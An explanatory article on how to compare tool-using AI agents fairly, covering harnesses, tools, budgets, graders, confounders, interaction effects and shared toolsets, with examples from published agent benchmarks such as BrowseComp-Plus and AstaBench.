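# Fair comparison of tool-using AI agents: matching tools and training data before crediting a gain

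## What goes into an agent's score

A language model only produces text. To search the web or run a program, it needs a *harness*, the software that builds its prompt, runs its tool calls and returns the results, manages its history and determines when to stop. An *agent* is the model together with its harness and tools. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, and publish the share of tasks solved. That score usually appears beside the model's name, as if it measured the model alone. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

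Many authors use "scaffold" for what others call a "harness". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of a question one of its authors posted online about what people mean by the two words. Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate software that hands out the tasks, records the attempts and grades them.

### One question, start to finish

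In *OpenResearcher*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) print a short run by a search agent they trained. The agent had to find which writer the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster quoted in its Word of the Day entry for 27 June 2022. The question comes from GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for AI assistants.

The harness begins by assembling a prompt from general instructions, the question and descriptions of three tools. "Search" takes a query and returns a list of results with short excerpts, "open" fetches a page, and "find" locates an exact string on the open page. A tool's name, description, arguments, call format and reply format make up its *tool interface*, which is the only part of the tool shown to the model. The *tool backend* is the system that carries out the call. For this question, the backend was a commercial service that returns live web results. On another benchmark,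 Li and colleagues kept the same three tools but used an index of a fixed document collection as the backend.

The model replies with some reasoning and a search call containing the site's name and the date. The harness passes the call to the backend and adds the returned text to the history. The top result is the entry for "jingoism", so the model opens it, then requests more lines of the page. By the fourth turn, the model has already named Annie Levin in its reasoning. It makes two more calls to check, then writes a final answer with a stated confidence of 99%. The loop ends because that message contains no tool call. If the model had kept searching, the harness would have stopped it at 200 turns.

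A *trajectory* is the record of such a run, including its messages, tool calls, tool replies and final answer. This one has only five tool calls, while the trajectories that Li and colleagues generated for training averaged 52.8.

A grader then marks the agent's answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. Here the grader is another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Graders differ in strictness. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) regraded four sets of runs released with *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), using a newer model as the grader. The same answers scored 1.5 to 2.9 points higher. Because the grader is part of the test rather than the agent, a fair comparison must use the same grader for every agent.

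### The five parts

Five things on the agent's side shape the score: the model, its fine-tuning, the tools, the harness and the budget.

The model may be closed or open-weight. A *closed model* is available only through its maker's service, and the maker publishes neither its weights (the numbers set by training) nor its training data. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model* and train it further, though its training data may still be secret. Most evaluators rent open-weight models from providers that run them, and the choice of provider can affect the score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, tested the same open models through different providers and got different scores, partly because some providers cut answers short or returned errors.

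*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on task-related data. The model may imitate example trajectories, or it may learn by reinforcement, making its own attempts and receiving a reward for the good ones. A model that produces the examples for another model is called the *teacher model*. Li and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to produce more than 97,000 trajectories. They kept about 55,000 that reached the right answer and trained a smaller NVIDIA model to imitate them.

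The *base model* is the model before the fine-tuning under study. Model makers use the term more narrowly, for a model that has had only its initial training on bulk text and has not yet learned to follow instructions. The two senses can refer to different models. Li and colleagues say they started from a Nemotron-3-Nano checkpoint with "Base" in its name, but the row for the untrained model in their results omits "Base". If these are two different releases, the gap between the untrained and trained rows includes the effect of some of NVIDIA's training as well as theirs.

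Tools can also cause *leakage*, where test questions or answers reach the agent through training data, examples or live tools. An agent with a web browser may come across a page that hosts the benchmark's answers.

Most of the harness's decisions never appear in a results table. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists them for a typical run: how to put the prompt together, how to read the model's output, what to do with a malformed call, when to retry, how to shorten the history and when to stop. The harness has to shorten the history because a long run exceeds the amount of text a model can take in. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, the harness deletes all earlier tool calls and their results once the text reaches 95,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An evaluator can run every model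 in the same harness, called a *common harness*, or run each in its *native harness*, the one its maker built for it, such as Claude Code for the Claude models.

The *budget* is the limit on tokens, turns, tool calls, time or money for one task. Research groups set it in different units, so budgets are hard to compare. Li and colleagues allow their agent up to 200 turns. *Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) allows 600 tool calls. Hsu and colleagues allow 300 seconds per question and block all tools after 210 seconds, so the model has to answer from what it has found.

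### The usual results table

Papers that present a new open agent nearly always use the same layout for their results. The rows below come from the main table of *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, October 2026). The scores are percentages on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web.

| Kind of row | System | Score | Origin of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model with tools | GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | copied from an earlier report |
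| Closed model with tools | Gemini-3-Pro | 59.2 | copied from an earlier report |
| Open base model | Qwen3.5-9B | 18.3 | rerun in the Glasseek harness |
| Another group's fine-tuned agent | MiroThinker-v1.0-8B | 31.1 | copied from an earlier report |
| Another group's fine-tuned agent | Marco-DeepResearch-8B | 31.4 | copied from an earlier report |
| The authors' own agent | Glasseeker-9B | 61.6 | run in the Glasseek harness |

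The closed models in the table date from late 2025, so it does not show how such models performed when the paper appeared. The last column matters more here. Pang and colleagues use a dagger to mark the scores they measured themselves and state that unmarked scores keep their original settings. Many readers will overlook the dagger and treat the column as one experiment.

The four kinds of row can be paired in six ways, and only one pair comes close to isolating the effect of a single part. Glasseeker-9B is a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, and both ran with the same tools in the same harness. The 43-point gap between them is therefore good evidence that the fine-tuning affected the score, at least in this harness.

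Glasseeker-9B and Marco-DeepResearch-8B differ in all five parts. Zhu and colleagues built Marco-DeepResearch-8B on an older model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it on different data, with teachers that included GLM-5 and Kimi-K2, and gave it different tools and a budget of 600 calls. Their harness also clears the history and restarts when a run goes badly, and has the agent check its candidate answers. On a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, this procedure raised the score from 17.3 to 32.3 with no change to the model. The 30-point gap between the two agents therefore can't be attributed to their training data alone.

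The comparison that gets the most attention, Glasseeker-9B against a closed model, is no fairer. Glasseeker-9B scores 2.4 points higher than Gemini-3-Pro, but the closed model's score comes from another test with its own tools, harness and budget. Pang and colleagues also block websites known to host benchmark answers, which may not have been done in the earlier test. The remaining comparisons have the same problem. Comparing the base model with a closed model or a rival's agent means comparing a rerun score with a copied one, and comparing a rival's agent with a closed model relies on scores copied from two different reports.

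Rerunning a competitor partly fixes this problem. Pang and colleagues ran GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, in their own harness, and it scored 66.0. It had the same tools and harness as Glasseeker-9B, so the two systems differ only in the models and how their makers trained them.

### Confounders

A *confounder* is a difference between the compared systems that affects the score but is not what the claim is about. One example is the search engine behind an agent's search tool. Chen and colleagues measured its effect directly in August 2025 by running each model twice on the same questions and documents, changing only the engine. They compared BM25, a long-established method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural model that ranks them by similarity of meaning. Rerunning a system with one part removed or replaced to measure that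 part's contribution is called an *ablation*.

With BM25, OpenAI's o3 answered 49.28% of the questions correctly. With the neural engine it answered 63.49%. The agent that Li and colleagues published in March 2026 scored 54.8% on the same benchmark using the neural engine. Set beside o3 with BM25, the small open agent wins by more than five points, and its makers could announce that their training had beaten a leading closed model. Set beside o3 with the engine the open agent itself used, it loses by almost nine. (Li and colleagues make no such claim about o3, and the two systems also differed in other tools and in budget, so even the second comparison is not clean.)

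The same search engine swap helped some models more than others, adding 20.8 points to GPT-4.1's score, 14.2 to o3's and 6.9 to that of the open-weight Qwen3-32B. This is an *interaction*, meaning that one part's effect depends on another part. Where interactions are large, subtracting a fixed number of points from a score cannot correct for a better search engine.

BM25's weaker result in the o3 example came from the combination of engine, settings and harness, not from the engine alone. Hsu and colleagues tested BM25 again with GPT-5, adjusting its settings for long documents, letting the agent page through up to 1,000 results instead of the five shown in the earlier set-up, and using their own harness. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 74.6%, slightly above the 73.0% that GPT-5 had reached with the neural engine in the original set-up.

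Results like these explain why evaluators began to give every system the same tools. Live search services change from day to day and their workings are hidden, so Chen and colleagues replaced the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents and paired it with 830 questions that can be answered from it. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) similarly built shared search tools for scientific literature in *AstaBench*, because without them a winning agent may be more capable or may just have a better source of information. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) also runs six open-weight models in the same harness with the same two tools. This control shows which model, with whatever training it has had, does best with a given set of tools.

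A higher score does not show why an agent won. An open agent may lead because its makers found a better way to train it or because they had better training examples. Giving rival open models the same training data separates these explanations by showing whether another model or method would have gained as much from the same examples. *G-ReAct* (2026) goes part of the way by training its own method on questions sampled from two rival projects, 1,898 from OpenSeeker and 618 from DeepDive. *CAFE* (2026) instead holds the starting model fixed and compares several ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training data can't be matched for closed models, because outsiders can neither see nor repeat their training.

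Practice is still mixed. *Jais 3*, from November 2026, tests models of up to 36 billion parameters on the fixed collection with one shared search index. It tests its largest model and competing closed models on the original BrowseComp, using harnesses that differ between models, and warns that those scores are "not strictly comparable".

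## Turning a claimed gain into a comparison that can test it

A difference between two agents' scores tests a claim only if the agents differ in the part the claim is about and match in everything else that affects the score. Developers often change several parts of an agent and look for an explanation of the gain afterwards. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) described this habit before tool-using language models were common. Researchers would propose many changes at once without ablations, and sometimes just one of the changes was responsible for the whole improvement. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers published between 1981 and 2024, traces such complaints back to the early 2000s, when researchers were already objecting to comparisons that combined several modelling choices or gave the systems different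 amounts of training data.

### The score as a function of five parts

Fix the tasks and the grader. The agent's score then depends on the five parts described earlier:

S(model, fine-tuning, tools, harness, budget)

"Fine-tuning" here covers both the training data and the training method. Zhang and colleagues use a shorter form, B(M, H), where M is the model and H is the harness, including its tools and budget. The longer form suits open agents better because their makers tend to change the fine-tuning and the tools together.

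Suppose two agents have the same model, tools, harness and budget, and differ only in their fine-tuning, which is f₀ for the old agent and f₁ for the new one. If we omit the shared parts from the notation, the gap between their scores is S(f₁) − S(f₀). Apart from chance variation between runs, only the fine-tuning can explain that gap.

Now let the tools change as well, from t₀ to t₁. The gap becomes S(f₁, t₁) − S(f₀, t₀), which is the sum of two effects:

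[S(f₁, t₀) − S(f₀, t₀)] + [S(f₁, t₁) − S(f₁, t₀)]

The left bracket is the gain from fine-tuning with the old tools, and the right bracket is the gain from then switching to the new tools. The score S(f₁, t₀) appears in the two brackets with opposite signs, so it cancels and can't be recovered from the total. A gap of 30 points could be 30 + 0, 0 + 30 or 45 − 15.

Matching removes confounders such as a difference in search engines. If both agents use the same engine, nobody needs to know how many points it adds. Matching doesn't remove interactions, though, so the gap between the agents may be larger or smaller with different tools, a different harness or a different budget.

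In *ProtAgent*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a comparison that comes close to this ideal. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer questions about proteins by calling bioinformatics programs and databases. They compared two ways of assigning rewards within a run. Under the step-level method, each tool call receives its own reward plus all later rewards in the run. Under the episode-level method, every call receives the same total, so a useless call in a successful run gets the same reward as a useful one. Both versions started from the same checkpoint and used the same training questions, reward, tools and budget. Over three training runs each, the step-level version averaged 61.4% on the test and the episode-level version 42.7%. This 18.7-point difference is good evidence for the step-level method, at least for this model and these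 tools.

### Which comparison each claim needs

Authors make several kinds of claim from similar-looking tables, and each kind needs its own comparison.

| Claim | What should differ | What must be equal |
|---|---|---|
| "Our training method is better" | The training method | Base model, training data, tools, harness, budget |
| "Our data are better" | The content of the training data | Base model, method, amount of data, tools, harness, budget |
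| "Our tools are better" | The tools | Model and its fine-tuning, harness, budget |
| "Our agent beats closed product X" | Anything, with both systems as shipped | Tasks and grader |
| "Our model is as capable as X" | The model | Tools, harness, budget, and the amount of adaptation to the task |

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own runs, so two methods never train on the same runs even if they start from the same questions. Wang and colleagues matched the questions and let each version generate its own runs. That is the right choice, because the runs a method produces are part of what the method does.

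Testing a claim that one training set is better than another requires equal amounts of data, because more examples often help whatever their quality. The unit used to measure the amount also matters. A trajectory with fifty tool calls contains far more text than one with five, so two training sets with the same number of trajectories can differ greatly in size.

Testing a claim about tools requires running the same model with both sets of tools, preferably a model that was trained on neither. A model trained with one search tool has learned that tool's arguments and style of output, and it may do worse with a better tool it has never seen.

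The claim about a closed product is the only one in the table that doesn't require matching parts, because putting the product in someone else's harness would test a system that nobody sells. Both agents should run as their makers ship them, on the same tasks and at about the same time, with the cost of each stated. Timing matters because the service behind a closed model can change. When Wang and colleagues reran the closed model Qwen3-Max on an earlier paper's protein questions, it scored 56.9, where that paper had reported 64.3. The earlier paper used a preview version, and the service had since changed. Two other models scored within a point of their published averages, which makes a fault in the rerun less likely, although the test had only 100 questions.

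Claims about capability are the hardest to support because they need equal adaptation, which means fine-tuning both models for the task or neither. On their main test of 1,000 questions, Wang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter agent scored 61.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60.8%, with the same tools, prompt and budget. These scores don't show that the small model is as capable as GPT-5.5, because it had trained on these kinds of question with these tools, while GPT-5.5 had only a prompt. Qwen3-8B without that training scored 14.1% with the same tools, so a comparison of the two models as their makers released them should set 14.1% against 60.8%. Wang and colleagues make the narrower claim that a specialised small agent is competitive under their protocol, and they state that the comparison does not isolate the model from other differences, such as the settings for random sampling.

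### A worked example with four scores

The following numbers are invented. A research group takes a base model, fine-tunes it and gives it a set of tools. The harness and the budget stay the same throughout. The group runs all four combinations and gets these percentages:

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 35 |
| Fine-tuned model | 24 | 50 |

The finished agent scores 30 points more than the bare base model. How much of that comes from the training?

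One way to answer is to add the tools and the training one at a time and credit each with the points it adds. If the group adds the tools first, the score rises from 20 to 35, and the training then raises it to 50, so each gets 15 points. If the group starts with the training, the score rises from 20 to 24, and the tools then raise it to 50, so the training gets 4 points and the tools get 26. Both calculations are correct and add up to the same 30-point gain, but tools and training get equal credit in the first, while the tools get more than six times as much as the training in the second.

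The two answers differ because of the interaction. Alone, the training adds 4 points and the tools add 15. If the two effects simply added up, the finished agent would score 20 + 4 + 15 = 39. It scores 50, and the remaining 11 points appear only when the model has both. In terms of the four cells:

interaction = 50 − 35 − 24 + 20 = 11

Whichever part comes last in the walk collects these 11 points. If the interaction were zero, the order wouldn't matter.

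| Way of splitting the 30 points | Training | Tools | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools added first | 15 | 15 | – |
| Training added first | 4 | 26 | – |
| Joint effect kept apart | 4 | 15 | 11 |
| Average of the two orders | 9.5 | 20.5 | – |

Other fields, such as banking, have long faced this problem. Banks explain why one run of a financial forecast differs from the last by replacing the inputs one at a time. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) warns that the amounts credited to the inputs always add up exactly to the total difference, but each amount can change a great deal with the order of replacement. A common remedy is to average each part's credit over all possible orders, which gives its *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) argues for averaging in the general case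 because there is no reason to prefer one order over another. With two parts, averaging splits the interaction equally between them, so training gets 4 + 5.5 and tools get 15 + 5.5.

Nothing about the agent justifies splitting the joint effect in half. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, prefers to report the joint effect separately because it belongs to neither part alone. She gives the example of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. A step-by-step calculation would credit the pleasure of drinking it to whichever was added last. The choice of how to treat the joint effect can even reverse a finding. Naszodi studied why the share of couples with equal levels of education changed over time. For Romania between 1977 and 1992, the effect of changing preferences is negative if the joint effect is reported separately, and positive if the joint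 effect is counted as part of it.

The gain from training or from tools depends on what the agent already has, so no single split of the total gain between them is correct. According to the table, a developer who already has the tools and is considering paying for the training should expect it to add 15 points. A developer whose product can't use tools should expect training to add 4. A developer who already has the fine-tuned model and is deciding whether to connect it to the tools should expect them to add 26.

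Readers can use the four scores to answer all of these questions and to calculate any split they like, but if a paper reports only a split, they are left with the one its authors chose. Epidemiologists take a similar view of two exposures that jointly raise the risk of a disease. Their reporting guidance, *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, describes a layout that shows separate and joint effects side by side, using the example of oral contraceptives and a gene mutation that each make blood clots more likely.

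With four cells, readers can also choose the scale on which they measure the interaction. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a primer for medical researchers, points out that the size of an interaction, and even whether there is one, depends on whether effects add or multiply. In the invented example, the tools multiply the base model's score by 1.75 and the training multiplies it by 1.2. If these effects multiplied, the finished agent would score 42, which makes the interaction 8 points instead of the 11 found by adding. Other sets of scores show an interaction on one scale and none on the other, so a paper that reports an interaction should name the scale.

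### What two rows leave out

Many papers would report only the 20 and the 50, which show that the finished agent is better than the base model but not why. Suppose the base model with tools scored 50 and the fine-tuned model without them scored 20. The tools would then account for the whole gain, and the training would have added nothing. If those two scores were swapped, the training would account for the whole gain. If both were 20, neither the tools nor the training would help without the other. All three cases are consistent with the same 20 and 50, so distinguishing them requires the two missing scores, and testing more questions would not help.

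A better comparison is 35 and 50, where both agents have the tools and only the training differs, as with Glasseeker-9B and its base model. Even this comparison doesn't show whether the model learned to use the tools better, which is the usual assumption in papers on tool-using agents, or became better at the tasks in general.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested that assumption. They trained two models that read images, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, to use a tool that crops and enlarges part of a picture. At regular points in the training they scored each model with the tool and without it. Their analysis rests on a simple identity:

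gain with tools = gain without tools + change in the gap between the two

In the invented example, this is 15 = 4 + 11. The 11 is the interaction, the growth in the gap between using tools and not using them, from 15 points to 26. For the real models, Ma and colleagues added up the sizes of both terms over the whole training run. The change in the gap made up 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. The rest was improvement that also appeared without the tool. For Qwen3-VL, whose earlier training had included the tool, the interaction was negative because its score without the tool rose faster than its score with it.

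A table that reports only scores with tools would have hidden this, and it can also hide cases where tools don't improve the score. *PRIOR* (2026) compares models that were trained on different example trajectories and then went through the same reinforcement learning. At the end of training, one of them still called a tool on about 75% of problems, yet it scored 67.67% with tools and 67.66% without. Anyone who saw only the score with tools and the frequent tool calls would probably have credited the tools with some of the result.

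### Filling in the missing cells

Few studies yet test every model with every harness. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that researchers rarely ask directly how much of a gain comes from the harness and how much from the model, and it varies the two independently to find out. Zhang and colleagues call a two-by-two grid of models and harnesses the smallest valid design for answering that question.

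An incomplete grid can still give a lower bound on the interaction between training and tools. Wang and colleagues reported three of the four scores for their protein agent: 14.1% for the base model with tools, 61.0% for the trained model with tools and 25.5% for the trained model without them. They did not report a score for the base model without tools. The interaction is 61.0 − 14.1 − 25.5 plus the missing score, and since no score can be below zero, it is at least 21.4 points. So the training and the tools relied heavily on each other in this agent, and any claim that one of them produced "most" of the gain would depend on which was added first.

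The relative contributions of tools and training also vary by task within the same test. On questions about enzymes, removing the tools cut the trained agent's score from 58.0% to 11.5%. On questions about disordered regions of a protein, removing them cut the score only from 84.0% to 73.0%, while the base model scored 9.0% with every tool available. Most of the gain on those questions evidently came from training, and some of it may have come from learning the expected form of answer, which the training examples also taught.

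To fill the cell for a fine-tuned model without tools, an evaluator can either train the model with tools and remove them for the test, as Wang and colleagues did, or train it without tools from the start. The first method could overstate the tool's value, because a model that has learned to rely on a tool might do badly without it. Ma and colleagues trained models both ways and tested them without the tool. Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.6% after training with the tool and 64.4% after training without it, while Qwen3-VL scored 68.1% and 67.8%, respectively. The choice made little difference in their setting, but it could matter more for agents that depend on search.

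Interactions can also be large and negative. *ClawsBench* (2026) tests agents on office work in simulated workspaces, with two optional kinds of support called "skills" and "meta". For the closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro in a harness called OpenClaw, skills alone raised task success by 47 points and meta alone by 54. The interaction was −51, so both together added about 50 points, not 101. If the supports are added one at a time, the first gets nearly all the credit, so meta is worth 54 points if added first but only 3 if added second. This is probably a ceiling effect, because either support alone is enough for the tasks that the model can do at all. A smaller model in the same family, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gained less from each (22 and 26 points) and showed no clear interaction.

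When each part has two settings, every extra part doubles the number of cells in the grid. Five parts need 32 runs, and there are 120 orders in which to add them. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five components (tools, reasoning, reflection, memory and planning) around a model with 8 billion parameters and averaged each component's effect over all the orders. On 100 school mathematics problems, planning's average effect was −5.7 points. Removing planning from the agent with all five components made a much larger difference, raising its score from 24% to 42%. The average is smaller because it includes many cases in which planning did less harm. The scores are rough with only 100 problems, but the example shows why an average effect is a poor guide to the effect of removing a part from a finished agent.

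### The objection that an agent is one system

Some developers will consider this kind of comparison irrelevant. Customers use a whole agent, no model acts without some harness, and a model that its maker trained for one set of tools may never run with another. On this view, the model and its harness produce the score together, so it makes no sense to ask how much of it belongs to the model.

The biologist Richard Lewontin made a version of this argument about genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), he imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's share by counting the bricks he laid. But if one man only prepares the mortar that the other builds with, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks is a senseless way to divide the credit. Lewontin concludes that when causes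 interact, nobody can say how much of the result each one contributed.

Lewontin is right about shares, as the four splits of the same 30 points show, but his argument doesn't apply to differences. "With these tools, in this harness, the training raised the score from 35 to 50" has a fixed meaning that another group can check, unlike "half of this agent's score is due to training." Lewontin himself proposed studying what he called the norm of reaction, a table that gives the outcome for each combination of genes and environment, and the four-cell table is the equivalent for an agent.

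Zhang and colleagues grant that the objection describes deployment correctly. They observe that people read a single benchmark score in three incompatible ways: as a fact about the model, as a sign of the field's progress, and as a fact about the agent that someone might deploy. Only the last reading works without further evidence. A company choosing between two finished products can therefore ignore what deserves credit for a gain, and should compare how well each product does the company's own work and at what price.

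A claim about a model or a training method is useful to others only if it holds in their setups. People who read that a method adds 15 points want to use it on their own model with their own tools. If the points came from a better search engine, they won't get the same gain from the method alone. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) similarly requires anyone crediting a harness component to establish what the component changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses.

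The objection still has some force where a cell of the grid is itself artificial. Ma and colleagues also tested models that could see the tool's description but could not run the tool. Qwen2.5-VL scored 42.6% in this condition and 48.4% when the description was removed too, while Qwen3-VL scored 40.0% and 53.0%. With the description left in, the "without tools" score partly measures how badly a model copes with a tool that doesn't work, so using it as the baseline credits the tool with reversing a drop that the evaluators caused. Ma and colleagues therefore used the condition with no description as their baseline.

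## Giving every system the same tools

Two agents that both have "web search" may be using very different tools. Their tools match only if the same backend answers the calls, using the same data, and both models see the same tool interface. To match them, an evaluator can fix the backend and its data, set a cutoff date, publish one set of tool descriptions, fix what the tools return and allow, switch off any built-in tools, and log every call.

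### Fixing the backend and the date

The evaluator first chooses the search index, code sandbox or database behind each tool and keeps a copy for later tests. Without a copy, agents tested a month apart would search different versions of the web, and nobody could repeat the earlier test. A copy of a code sandbox must include the installed software. Ai2, the research institute behind AstaBench, supplies a Dockerfile, a set of instructions for building the same software environment on any computer.

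A fair comparison needs to fix how the search engine divides documents as well as the documents themselves, because scores depend on both. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-weight search model, Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B-A3B, in its maker's harness on the fixed collection of BrowseComp-Plus. The model scored 63.13% when the engine indexed whole documents and 65.66% when the same engine indexed overlapping passages of up to 1,024 tokens. Some of this small difference may be due to chance, but a paper that names only the collection and the engine omits how the documents were indexed.

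A cutoff date is necessary wherever the backend's data keep growing. AstaBench's literature tools search a growing collection of papers, so without a cutoff, an agent tested in 2026 could find papers that did not exist for an agent tested in 2025, including papers that discuss the benchmark's own questions. Bragg and colleagues therefore limit the tools to papers from before a set date, which is 17 October 2024 for questions about biology papers and 1 June 2025 for a task that involves finding computer science papers. The cutoff applies only to the tools, so a model whose training text runs into 2026 may still have learned from the later papers.

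### Fixing what the model sees

The evaluator should give every model the same tool names, descriptions and arguments, and publish them in full. If one group describes its tool as "search" while another adds advice on how to phrase a query, the second group's model gets extra help that won't appear in the results table. Chen and colleagues print their whole prompt, which instructs the model to alternate between reasoning and searching, allows several searches, and requires an explanation with sources, a short answer and a confidence score.

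Chen and colleagues gave this prompt to every model except Search-R1-32B, an open model that kept the different prompt it had been fine-tuned to search with. An unfamiliar prompt may handicap a fine-tuned model, but if the model keeps its own prompt, the interfaces no longer match. Running such a model with both prompts would show how much the prompt matters. Search-R1-32B scored at most 10.36%, so another prompt would have to add about 60 points to bring it level with GPT-5. But Qwen3-32B also scored 10.36% with the shared prompt, and even a small effect of the prompt would break that tie.

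The evaluator also has to fix how many documents a search returns and how much of each document. Chen and colleagues return the top five, each cut to its first 512 tokens. They found that for 86.5% of the questions, at least one of the documents labelled as containing the answer still contains it after the cut. For the other 13.5%, an agent with only this tool can't read the answer in any of the labelled documents.

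Agents that share an index can still get very different text from it. Vuong and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in three harnesses on BrowseComp-Plus, with the same passage index, grader and limit on the length of the history:

| Harness | Tokens returned per search | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 26,316 | 84.70 |
| OpenResearcher | 3,690 | 91.45 |
| CORE | 3,365 | 94.94 |

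The Tongyi harness also has a second model summarise the pages that the agent opens, while CORE, which Vuong and colleagues built themselves, reorders the results with an additional ranking model. A narrower test kept the harness the same and gave the Tongyi model a single search tool. Accuracy rose from 62.61% when the tool ranked passages with the basic engine alone to 70.84% when it reordered them and returned only the most relevant snippet from each. So even when two agents "used the same index", their tools could account for a difference of eight or ten points.

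Researchers also have to decide how much text a tool can return when an agent searches without a search engine. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents terminal commands for searching the collection's files directly, and a single command can return thousands of matching lines. With GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model, accuracy was 75% when each command's output was capped at 50,000 characters and 69% when it was capped at 20,000. The test had only 100 questions, so the six-point difference could easily be chance, but repeating either test still requires knowing the cap.

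Error messages need to match too. The code notebook in AstaBench returns a timeout message if code runs for more than five minutes. If another harness returned nothing, its model could not distinguish slow code from code that produces no output, and might waste several turns running it again. Similarly, if a failed search returns an empty list, the model cannot distinguish it from a search with no matches.

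Permissions determine which files an agent may read, which commands it may run and whether its code can reach the internet. Agents described as having "terminal access" in two different papers may therefore have very different permissions. In the terminal experiment, GPT-5.4 nano scored 61% when it could only read files and search them for patterns of text, and 73% when it could run any shell command. With the full shell, it also made nearly twice as many tool calls and cost almost three times as much per question. The sample is again only 100 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

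### Built-in tools and logs

Some harnesses and model services come with their own tools, which stay available unless the evaluator turns them off. Li, Zhang and colleagues also ran their method in Claude Code, where they disabled web search, the page fetcher and subagents, which are further model runs that the main agent can start. With web search on, the agent could have bypassed the fixed collection and perhaps found the answers online. Subagents would have given it extra computation. The researchers also blocked the directory that held the benchmark's data, which would have been especially risky to leave open because the agent mainly searched through files.

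Logs let an evaluator check that these restrictions worked. Each entry should contain the call, its arguments, the full reply and the time. AstaBench's software saves a log of every run and computes the score and cost from it. Ai2 lists traceable logs and source code among the features of its leaderboards. Other groups can then check a score or regrade the answers without paying for new runs.

Researchers can also use logs to correct a wrong explanation of a score. Chen and colleagues' search counts show that Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average, although its prompt included an instruction to use the tool. It answered most questions correctly when they gave it the supporting documents, so its low accuracy seems to come from searching too little rather than from misreading what it found.

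In the terminal experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.0% on BrowseComp-Plus using terminal commands in Claude Code, and 69.0% using the usual set-up with a neural search engine. Most of the terminal agent's advantage came from what it did after reaching a useful document, rather than from finding documents that the search engine missed. Li, Zhang and colleagues looked at the 176 questions that only the terminal agent answered correctly. In 142 of them, the agent with the search engine had found at least one of the key documents, and in 59 it had found them all. Some of the advantage may have come from Claude Code, since the two agents did not share a harness.

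### Serving one toolset to many agents

Developers usually write tools for a particular harness. Adapting a tool to another harness takes work and may change its description, default settings or reply format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard way to connect agents to tools that run separately from them. With MCP, an evaluator can set up one search tool for every agent that supports the protocol, instead of maintaining a version for each harness.

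Bragg and colleagues serve AstaBench's eight literature tools this way. Among other things, the tools search for passages, find papers by topic or title, and list a paper's citations or an author's publications. According to Ai2's *Agent Tools*, the collection behind them covers more than 225 million papers, over 12 million of them in full text. For coding tasks, agents get a notebook that runs Python and keeps its variables from one call to the next. Code in the notebook can also call the literature tools, so an agent that acts by writing programs has the same sources as one that calls tools one at a time.

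Even when agents share a connection to their tools, the comparison may not be matched, because a harness can shorten a tool's reply before the model sees it, and an agent may have other tools besides the shared ones. Outsiders can't replace the search tools in commercial research products, so a benchmark that includes these products has to label which results come from matched tools.

### How AstaBench labels its agents

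AstaBench combines 11 benchmarks with more than 2,400 problems, from searching the literature and running code to carrying out small research projects from idea to report. In 2025, Bragg and colleagues tested 57 agents in 22 classes, where a class is one agent design that may run with several models. They gave each agent one of three labels:

| Label | Tools used | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Only the tools supplied with the task | ReAct |
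| Custom interface | The agent's own tools, working on the same date-limited papers or in an equivalent code sandbox | Asta Paper Finder, Smolagents Coder |
| Fully custom | Tools outside those limits | Asta v0, OpenAI Deep Research |

ReAct is a simple general design that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. In mid-2026, Ai2 still marked leaderboard submissions as "Standard Tools" if the only literature tools they used were AstaBench's. To get the mark on a task that involves repeating published experiments, an agent must use the supplied notebook and run code nowhere else. A separate label records whether an agent's code and model weights are public.

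Asta v0, which combines several of Ai2's specialised agents, came first in the 2025 results with 53.0%. Without the labels, a reader would not know that it used non-standard tools. The best agent with standard tools was ReAct running GPT-5, at 44.0%. Bragg and colleagues take the nine-point lead as a sign that tools designed for science can help agents significantly.

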